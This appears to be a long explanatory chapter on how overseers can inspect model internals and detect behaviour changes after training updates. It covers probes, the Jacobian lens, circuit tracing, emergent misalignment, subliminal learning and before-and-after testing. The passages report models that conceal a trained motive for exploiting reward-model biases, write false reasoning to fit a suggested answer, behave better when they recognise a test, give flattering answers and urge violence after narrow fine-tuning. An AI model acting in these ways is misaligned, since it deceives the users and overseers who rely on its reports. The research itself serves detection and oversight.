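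Astra's design started a related argument. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more steps of computation before writing a token. Several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until no readable reasoning was left. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Both men co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which had already listed new architectures as a threat to monitorability and suggested that developers who deploy such a design should document the decision in the system card.

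### Reading activations with probes

A probe is a simple test that reads one property from a model's activations, whether or not the model's output mentions it. To check whether a medical model's activations encode that a patient is pregnant, an analyst could build a probe as follows.

1. She collects prompts that imply pregnancy in different ways, and similar prompts that don't.
2. She runs the model on all of them and records the activations at one layer.
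3. She subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first. The result is a direction, *v*.
4. For a new patient with activations *h*, she calculates the product *v* · *h*. A high score indicates pregnancy, and she sets the threshold using examples she held back.

The probe can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, she changes the activations along *v* to resemble those for a patient who isn't pregnant, and checks whether the recommendation changes.

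A probe needs a new set of examples for every property. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs none, the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations at one position *t* would shift the model's final-layer activations at that position and every later one, *t*′. They average this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix:

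*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

To read a new activation, researchers multiply it by *J*(ℓ) and apply the model's usual last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

In one test, the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" component of the activations for the "ant" component and left the rest unchanged, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, swapping concepts produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When a swap fails, the model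 may have reached its answer in another way, or the lens may have captured the concept poorly.

Other experiments show that a reading can mislead without an intervention to test it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and swapped the language in the activations, for example from Spanish to French. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so an analyst could not have told from the reading alone which answers depended on that representation.

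Analysts can also make the opposite error of concluding that information is absent because it doesn't appear in a reading. When the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens until the researchers asked a question that required the count.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to examine probes. They built a probe for the unstated concept in each of 90 prompts, much as in the steps above, and split it into a part that lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from acting through the lens directions. Most of what the probes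 detected therefore had little influence on the answer except through those directions.

These experiments also support part of the argument for monitoring written reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the strongest lens directions, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on school mathematics problems that it had to answer directly. Its performance fell far less when it could write out the steps, which suggests that it did some of its reasoning in the text. During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Suppressing them could bring out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before, so a model may do well on such a test partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

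The lens has a limited vocabulary, because each direction corresponds to a single token and many important concepts take several. Its readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the layers. But the basic technique isn't confined to Anthropic's models, since Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Splitting activations into features

With both probes and the lens, researchers look for a property or token specified in advance. With other methods, they try to discover what the activations contain. Studying individual neurons, the model's basic computing units, is of limited use because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns across many neurons that each correspond to something a person can name.

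A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such patterns. It converts the activations *h* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from the list. In a basic version,

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*)  and  *ĥ* = *W*₂*f*

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *ĥ* is the rebuilt version. Training adjusts *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b* to minimise

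‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Training also limits the size of the columns of *W*₂, because the network could otherwise shrink the penalty by rescaling. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. To test a label, they strengthen or suppress the feature inside the model and observe how the output changes.

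A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with attribution graphs, which diagram the steps from a particular prompt to a particular output token.

1. The researchers train a related network, a cross-layer transcoder. Its features predict what the model's neurons will add at each layer, instead of rebuilding activations that are already there. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used up to 30 million features.
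2. They run the prompt and record which features are active. They add error terms to make up for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from earlier ones.
3. They calculate the strength of the link from each feature *s* to each later feature *t* as *A* = *a* × *w*. Here *a* is how active *s* is, and *w* is how much each unit of that activity raises or lowers the input to *t*.
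4. They remove weak links and features. This typically leaves a tenth of the graph's nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones together by hand.
6. They suppress or replace these groups in the original model, and compare the results with what the graph predicts.

### A traced example

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). The model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

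The graph contained the two-step route. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas". The "Texas" features combined with "say a capital" features to raise the score of "Austin". The researchers then tested this route in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model produce words that weren't capitals.

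In the most direct test, the researchers replaced the features for "Texas" with the features for "California" from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the step through the state affected the answer. But the graph also contained direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the memorised association also contributed, and an explanation that mentioned only the two-step reasoning would be incomplete.

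### How far to trust a graph

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even in these, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model did. An overseer reviewing one disputed diagnosis could not be sure that the method would explain it.

One reason is that the graph describes a substitute for the model. In an 18-layer test model, a substitute that replaced the neurons' contributions with transcoder features gave the same top token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. Error terms make the two outputs match for a given prompt, but nobody can interpret those terms, and the substitute may still respond differently from the model when an analyst changes something.

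Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predicted the effects of interventions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature (1 would be perfect agreement). When they made the same change in the substitute and original models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly after that. Because the method holds attention fixed, it can't explain why the model drew on one part of the prompt and not another, which may be what a doctor wants to know about an answer based on a medical record.

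The results of interventions also need careful interpretation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. If the model was replacing the suppressed digit with a copy of the other one, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. These tests provide good support for a separate last-digit pathway, but not for this explanation of how the model replaces a missing digit.

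Despite these limits, a graph can sometimes reveal that a chain of thought is false. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the final answer as 4. The model had no means of calculating the cosine directly, but its written solution gave a value of 0.8 and multiplied it by 5, as in an ordinary calculation. The graph showed that the model had obtained 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed features along this route, the model became less likely to write 0.8, and when they suggested a different answer, the working changed to match it. On a problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64, a misleading suggestion did not change the final result.

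The researchers had a clear guess about what they would find in these cases, so the experiment doesn't show that an auditor could find false reasoning without such a guess. Most auditors would also need the developer's help, since the method requires access to the weights. For models with public weights, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) provides software for making the graphs. Researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the work, as Neuronpedia describes.

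Lindsey and colleagues also traced behaviour that a model had learned to conceal. Other researchers had trained it on documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models, which score outputs during reinforcement learning. Further training taught it to exploit those biases and penalised it for mentioning them, so it did not disclose the motive when asked. One feature represented the biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations tested, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format.

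Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of one odd behaviour, adding a verse about the poem the model had just written, from about 48% to 12%. Another, recommending chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, depended more on separate pathways. The model had been trained directly on the chocolate habit but not on the extra verse, which suggests that direct training had created a second pathway to the same kind of behaviour.

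## How training on new data changes a model's behaviour

The model that put chocolate in recipes also added verses to its poems, although nobody had trained it directly to do that. Training often has effects beyond its examples because the same weights produce all of a model's answers. When a developer adjusts the weights to improve one answer, other answers change too, including answers to questions that aren't in the new data.

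### What one training step does

A training example consists of an input *x* and the answer *y* that the developer wants. The training procedure first calculates the loss, usually −log *p*(*y* | *x*), which is large when the model gives that answer a low probability. It then calculates the gradient, a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Finally, it moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

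θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇*L*

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice, developers average the gradient over a batch of examples and repeat the step many times.

The step also affects a different answer *y*′ to a different input *x*′. To estimate the effect, an analyst multiplies the change in each weight by the sensitivity of the other answer to that weight, and adds up the results:

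Δ log *p*(*y*′ | *x*′) ≈ η ∇log *p*(*y*′ | *x*′) · ∇log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Training on the first example makes the second answer more likely if the two gradients mostly point the same way, and less likely if they mostly point in opposite directions. If the two answers depend on different weights, training on the first example hardly changes the likelihood of the second answer.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it predicts whether a patient has an infection from two inputs, fever and cough, each recorded as 1 or 0:

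*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂)))

Both weights start at zero, so the model gives every patient a probability of 0.50. It then trains for one step on an infected patient who had both symptoms, so the input is (1, 1) and the label is 1. For this kind of model, the gradient of the log-probability is (label − prediction) × input, which here is (0.5, 0.5). With a learning rate of 0.5, each weight rises by 0.25.

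The prediction for that patient is now 0.62. The prediction for a patient with a fever but no cough, input (1, 0), has also risen, from 0.50 to 0.56. She was not in the training data, but both patients' predictions use the fever weight. The rule gives nearly the same result. The gradients (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have a dot product of 0.25, and multiplying by the learning rate gives a rise of 0.125 in the log-probability, or a prediction of 0.567 instead of the exact 0.562. The rule is slightly off because it treats a curve as a straight line, and the error would grow with a larger step.

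### Why some answers move more than others

For a model that chooses among many possible answers, Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break this effect into three parts:

Δ log *p*(*x*′) = −η *A*(*x*′) *K*(*x*′, *x*) *G*(*x*, *y*) + terms of order η²

The left side is a list of changes, one for each possible answer to *x*′. For a language model, the possible answers at each position are the tokens in its vocabulary.

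- *G* is the gap between the model's current probabilities for *x* and the answer it is training towards. If the model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, the gap is small and the step changes little.
- *K* measures how similar the two inputs are to the model. It multiplies the gradients of the model's raw scores for *x*′ by those for *x*, so it is large when the same weights affect both in the same way.
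- *A* adjusts for the model's current probabilities for *x*′, which must still add up to one after the step.

The two-weight model has only one raw score, so each part is a single number. The gap *G* is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, the similarity *K* is (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1, and *A* is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Multiplying all three together and then by −0.5 gives 0.125, as before.

The similarity is the hardest part for a person to judge, because it depends on the model's weights and not on what the inputs mean to a reader. Sometimes it matches what a reader would expect. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, trained a digit recogniser on a handwritten 4 and found that it became more likely to read a 9 as a 4, while its reading of a 0 hardly changed. The similarity can be less intuitive in language models, where Ren and Sutherland found that two texts by the same model can be very similar in this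 sense even if their meanings are unrelated. They also found that fine-tuning can make a model more likely to answer one question with the response to another, which may explain some invented answers.

The equation describes one small training step, and all three of its parts change as training continues. In the digit recogniser, the ranking of similarities between digits stayed fairly stable for most of training, so small effects in the same direction could build up. But Ren leaves out momentum, the use of earlier gradients in later steps, which many real training procedures include. The method is therefore better at explaining why an answer changed than at predicting the result of a whole update.

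Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Continuing this training for too long can make even the preferred responses less likely, which would surprise someone who had read only the data. Ren and Sutherland call the cause the squeezing effect. When training pushes down a response that the model already rarely gives, it also lowers the probability of nearly every other response, and the lost probability goes to whichever response was already the most likely. A dataset can therefore contain only good preferred responses and still leave the model less likely to produce them.

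### Forgetting

A later step can also partly undo an earlier one. Suppose the next patient has a fever, no cough and no infection, so the input is (1, 0) and the label is 0. One more step at the same learning rate lowers the fever weight from 0.25 to −0.03. The prediction for the patient with both symptoms, which the earlier step had raised to 0.62, falls to 0.55 because it also depends on the fever weight. The model has lost part of what it learned from the first record even though the two records are consistent, since fever with a cough may indicate an infection when fever alone does not.

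Large models differ in how much ability they lose when fine-tuned on new data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 narrow datasets, and tested them before and after on science questions, school mathematics and following instructions. On average across the datasets, Ministral-3-14B's scores fell by 6.7 percentage points and Gemma-3-4B's by 5.9, while the other six models stayed within 1.7 points of their earlier scores.

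Those tests did not detect another kind of damage. The share of coherent answers fell in every model, though by only 0.1 points in one. For Qwen3-8B it fell by 26.5 points, although its score on the three ability tests rose by 1 point. An overseer who checked only standard benchmarks would have concluded that the update did no harm.

These datasets were chosen because they cause misbehaviour, so the figures don't give the rate of forgetting in ordinary updates. But forgetting doesn't require harmful data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on number sequences from an ordinary model. Longer training made the copies worse at predicting ordinary text. The same procedure barely affected this ability in OLMo-1B, a larger model.

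Any update that trains a model on a narrow selection of cases risks making it forget what it learned earlier. Developers can reduce this risk by mixing in older examples, because the gradients from those examples counteract changes that would make the model's answers to them worse.

### New facts in the wrong places

New information can also turn up in answers where it doesn't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a text claiming that people in an invented setting associate joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model also used "vermilion" when describing human skin, sand and polluted water.

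To study this systematically, the team generated 1,320 short texts around 12 keywords, three each for colours, places, jobs and foods. The texts ranged from plain true statements to randomly ordered words. The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, during otherwise ordinary fine-tuning or further pretraining. In each batch of eight examples they replaced one with the new text, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They then gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and calculated a priming score:

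priming = average of [*p*(keyword after training) / *p*(keyword before training)]

The best predictor of this score was the probability the model gave the keyword at its place in the text before training on it. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 tended to spread to other answers, while more probable ones spread very little. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It also appeared after just three presentations of the text, even when the text was used only once every 20 batches, or in one of every 160 training examples.

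A model can have a high priming score and still give few wrong answers. If a keyword's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is 100, but a user would still hardly ever see the word. The vermilion example shows that the effect can change a model's actual answers, and Sun and colleagues confirmed that models produced a keyword more often when its probability was higher. They also found that the effect was much weaker on prompts about other themes, so a strange fact about a colour mostly affected statements about colours.

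The team reports that it does not yet know why surprising words spread more. The gap between a keyword's probability and 1 in a single training step can't explain it, because that gap is 0.99999 for a keyword with a probability of 0.00001 and still 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01. Another possible explanation is that a surprising text requires a larger total change before the model has memorised it, but memorisation and priming rose together in PaLM 2 and not in Llama or Gemma.

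Two remedies worked even without that explanation. In the first, the researchers rewrote a text to introduce the surprising word through intermediate ideas, which made the word more predictable. On the four worst texts for each keyword, this cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. The result also supports the view that surprise causes the spread and isn't just correlated with it. The second remedy was to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming by a median of 96%, with little loss of memorisation and no measured loss in predicting Wikipedia text.

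The texts were artificial, but the training procedures were ordinary, and real updates often contain facts to which the old version would have assigned a low probability, such as a new drug's unfamiliar name. The link between surprise and priming was much weaker when the team put the texts in the prompt instead of training the model on them. This gives a hospital some reason to add a new guideline to the documents its system searches rather than retrain the model.

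### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Training can spread a behaviour, as well as a fact, beyond the context in which the model learned it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to Domingues and colleagues, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated eradicating humans. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where narrow training makes a model misbehave on prompts outside the subject of the training.

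*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley's team used comparison datasets to look for the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not make the model broadly harmful, so training on code was not enough to produce the effect. Insecure code presented as educational material did not produce it either, so the vulnerabilities alone can't explain the result, and the context in which the model supplied them must have mattered. An automatic scan for vulnerable code would flag both insecure datasets but could not identify which one would make the model broadly harmful.

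Later work has reproduced the effect with other data, including bad medical and financial advice, but its size varies greatly. Most studies measure it with a few open questions, often the eight from the original work. Another language model scores each answer for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on the first and above 50 on the second. Domingues and colleagues replaced this with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They removed items on the subject of the training data. For 12 of the 13 datasets they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. They reported each result as

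shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the worst possible rate. The control models' shifts stayed near 0, which is good evidence that the bad answers, not the prompts, caused the shifts in the other models. Among the models trained on bad answers, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.31, and there was no clear relation between shift and model size.

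The near-zero result doesn't show that Qwen3.8-27B is immune. The researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Because of this model's unusual design, LoRA left one of its main pathways unchanged in 48 of its 64 layers, which the researchers suggest may have limited the effect. At the other extreme, Ministral's high score may partly reflect its loss of ability. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

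Their most useful result for an overseer is that, after training on insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions averaged 0.00 over the eight models, yet the broader test found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Scores on the eight questions did track the overall size of the change well across all model and dataset combinations, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour.

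Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that the reversal of the effect is less reliable than it first appears. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misbehaviour, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the recovered model misbehave again. A developer who tries to repair a model this way could mistake the effect of longer answers for a lasting repair.

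In the same study, a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests showed no strong sign of the problem. Emergent misalignment mainly appears as harmful answers to harmless questions, so a safety test made up of dangerous requests can miss it. Domingues and colleagues cite related work in which models passed standard tests after attempted remedies but still misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues.

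Researchers disagree about why training a model on narrow misbehaviour can make it misbehave more generally. Some think the training strengthens a "misaligned persona" already latent in the model, which some studies link to a few directions in its activations. Others think the model picks up the intent that the data implies, which fits the finding that insecure code doesn't cause the problem when it is presented as educational. Others point to the training process. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites an argument that general misbehaviour is easier to induce than misbehaviour confined to one task. The paper also examines whether the original model already represents narrow and broad misbehaviour as similar, which would make the spread less mysterious. As Domingues and colleagues observe, the evidence for each explanation comes from a different mix of models, data and training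 settings, so nobody has yet tested the explanations against one another.

Most demonstrations of emergent misalignment use data that researchers assembled to cause it, and few developers would knowingly fine-tune a product on insecure code alone. In less artificial cases, researchers have induced it through reward hacking, including during production reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with individually harmless examples, such as statements of aesthetic taste. An ordinary update can also change a model's manner broadly. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it made the model too flattering.

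### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the cases so far, a careful reader of the training data could have found the strange fact or the bad advice. This is harder with subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

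1. Researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as to love cats, and ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. Cloud's team found this reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B. They found no transfer between models that started training from different random weights.

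The team's theory explains why a shared starting point would matter. In a simplified version, the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + *d*, where *d* is the small change that gave it the trait. For any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* records how sensitive each output is to each weight. A training step that reduces half the squared difference moves the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of this movement with *d* is

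η‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

If the student and teacher have the same starting weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, never moves it away from the change that produced the teacher's trait, and usually moves it closer. If their starting weights differ, their outputs also differ for other reasons, and this no longer follows.

Work published in 2026 has weakened the condition but not removed it. Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment many times with small models that shared only some features. Their controls were students trained on numbers from an ordinary model. In the table, a run counts as a clear transfer only if the student named the target animal with a higher probability than any control did.

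| What teacher and student had in common | Clear transfers, as a share of runs | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

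Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but with number sequences it is far stronger when the models are the same. The table's medians leave out runs without clear transfer, so they overstate the typical effect between different models. The strongest of these transfers in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

The result is more worrying for on-policy distillation, which is closer to how developers train small models from large ones. The student writes text and trains to match the probabilities that the teacher gives each possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Filtering the text doesn't prevent this, because the student still trains on the teacher's probabilities for words such as "bear", even where those words never appear. When the researchers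 removed animal names from the training calculation as well, transfer fell sharply, though some remained when teacher and student were the same model.

Researchers also dispute how robust the effect is. LoRA represents the change to a table of weights as the product of two thin tables, and their width, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, and concluded that it is an artefact of LoRA. Tang and colleagues, however, obtained transfer when training all the weights of Pythia-160M, so transfer does not always require LoRA. Nief and colleagues used larger, instruction-trained models, and their result may still hold for those.

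Nief's team also showed that an overseer can easily miss the trait by testing the model with only its usual system prompt. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, using a system prompt that identified Qwen as ChatGPT. In one configuration, the fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt, but in only 0.9% when tested with Qwen's usual one.

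How the numbers carry the preference may depend on the model. Cloud's team found that shuffling the numbers across responses greatly reduced transfer, which suggests that their order matters. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often the teacher used it first in a response. These sequences preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher acts much like a random network when it writes the numbers, so only a student with the same starting weights can recover the bias. The transfers between different models are evidence against the need for the same starting weights.

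*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a more specific account, in which the instruction shifts the teacher's activations along one direction and the student learns a similar shift. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its data eliminated nearly all the transfer. Adding it to a model without the instruction produced data that transmitted the trait. These tests support the account more strongly than a correlation between the direction and the trait would.

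In all these experiments, researchers deliberately gave a model a trait, usually a preference for a particular animal, so the results don't show how often unwanted traits pass between commercial models. But training one model on another's output is common, and a developer who generates training examples with an earlier version of the same model creates conditions similar to those in which transfer was strongest.

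### What reading a dataset can tell an overseer

A reviewer who reads the new data can find wrong labels, dangerous advice and planted instructions. She can also notice what is missing. If an update contains only cases from one hospital department, she has reason to test whether the model still handles cases from other departments. In the experiments on insecure code, the same kind of code had different effects in different contexts, so she should read the requests as well as the answers.

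The size of an effect depends on the weights that training starts from as well as on the data. The same 13 datasets changed Ministral-3-14B a great deal and Qwen3.8-27B hardly at all. A fact that is new to one version of a model may be familiar to another, and finding out requires running the old version on the text. Methods that combine the data with the model, such as influence scores, are meant to estimate the effect of each example. Even with a good estimate, there is still reason to test the new version on subjects that the data never mentions.

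Reading the training data more closely doesn't help a reviewer detect subliminal learning. A file of numbers generated by a biased teacher model would look the same to her as one from an ordinary model. She could identify which file to investigate from a record of which model generated each one and how that model was trained.

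## Comparing behaviour before and after an update

Nobody can reliably predict from the training data alone what an update will change, so a tester has to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. The work has five steps.

1. Freeze the old version. The tester keeps its weights, instructions, settings and data sources so that she can run it again. If she can't keep the weights, she saves its responses before the update.
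2. Choose the inputs, and set some aside to check anything she finds in the rest.
3. Run both versions, keeping everything the same except the update. She also runs the old version a second time, to see how much its answers vary when nothing has changed.
4. Score all the responses by one standard. The scorer should see them in random order and not know which version wrote which.
5. Pair the two responses to each input, and look for differences within each task and each group of people as well as overall.

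### Regressions behind a better average

A regression is something the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose a hospital tests both versions of a diagnostic model on 1,000 past cases with known diagnoses. The old version gets 800 right and the new one 850. With those totals, there could be anywhere from 0 to 150 regressions. To find the actual number, the tester has to compare the two versions' answers case by case.

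| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 110 | 90 |

The new version corrected 110 of the old version's mistakes but misdiagnosed 60 (7.5%) of the 800 cases that the old version got right. Some of those 60 errors may be due to chance. If 20 right answers also turned wrong when the tester ran the old version again, chance could account for about a third of the apparent regressions.

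Which patients the regressions affect also matters. Suppose 50 of the 60 fall among the 100 patients over the age of 80. The old version diagnosed 80 of them correctly. The new version corrected 5 mistakes but added 50, so it gets only 35 right. For everyone else, accuracy rose from 80% to 91%. The hospital might still accept the update and keep the patients over 80 on the old version, but it can't make that choice if it sees only the overall gain of five points.

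Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Model ChangeLists*, summarise an update with two numbers:

*μ* = average of *d*  and  *σ*² = (average of *d*²) − *μ*²

Here *d* is the old version's error on a case minus the new version's error. For answers that are simply right or wrong, *d* is 1 for a corrected mistake, −1 for a regression and 0 otherwise. In the hospital's test, *μ* is 0.05 and *σ* is about 0.41. If the update had corrected 50 cases and broken none, *μ* would still be 0.05, but *σ* would be 0.22. A high *σ* suggests that the average describes few individual cases well.

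The team applied these measures to six updates of commercial services between 2020 and 2022. The models are out of date, but the results show how large a loss an overall gain can hide. Google's Cloud Vision, which labels the objects in images, became 0.7 percentage points more accurate across about 1.6 million pairs of an image and a possible label. But its accuracy at tagging a person fell by 17.7 points in black-and-white photographs and by 40.9 points when the person was playing baseball, and its accuracy at detecting stop signs fell by more than 60 points. The update could therefore have made the service worse for a newspaper searching its photograph archive.

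The dataset had no label for black-and-white photographs, so the researchers had to discover that group. They converted each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists, then grouped images that looked alike and whose results had changed in the same way. Software proposed a phrase to describe each group, and people checked it against the images and corrected it where necessary. Across three image-tagging services, the team found 63 significant declines in particular groups, 52 of them larger than five points. The team used a stricter significance threshold than usual because a tester who checks 100 groups at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms even when nothing has changed.

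The groups accounted for only 5–17% of the variation in how individual results had changed, so most of the changes did not fit any pattern the researchers could name. In tests of language models, small groups were also a problem. OpenAI's Text Davinci improved on 21.2% of questions after an update and got worse on 14%. It seemed to get worse at questions about basketball, but there were only 57 of them, too few to rule out chance.

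### Which inputs to use

Fixed benchmarks, sets of questions with agreed answers, are easy to repeat and give scores that testers can compare across many versions. But they measure only what their designers thought to include. They are also a poor guide to how often users will encounter a failure, since designers often choose questions for their difficulty.

A developer can test a new version in conditions closer to real use by replaying old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how. The researchers randomly sample users' messages to the old version, keep each conversation up to the sampled message, and have the new version write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts the known kinds to forecast how often they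 will occur after release. Once the new version is released, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations to check the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested replay on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about tool use. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 cases that allowed a comparison, while OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts predicted it in 7. Replay's median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

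Replay had more trouble beating a much simpler forecast, that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average, though it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An overseer most needs to know about these large changes, but she can't tell before the release which categories they will affect. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the real rates, but they had changed the procedure after the model's release, so the test was slightly easier than a true forecast.

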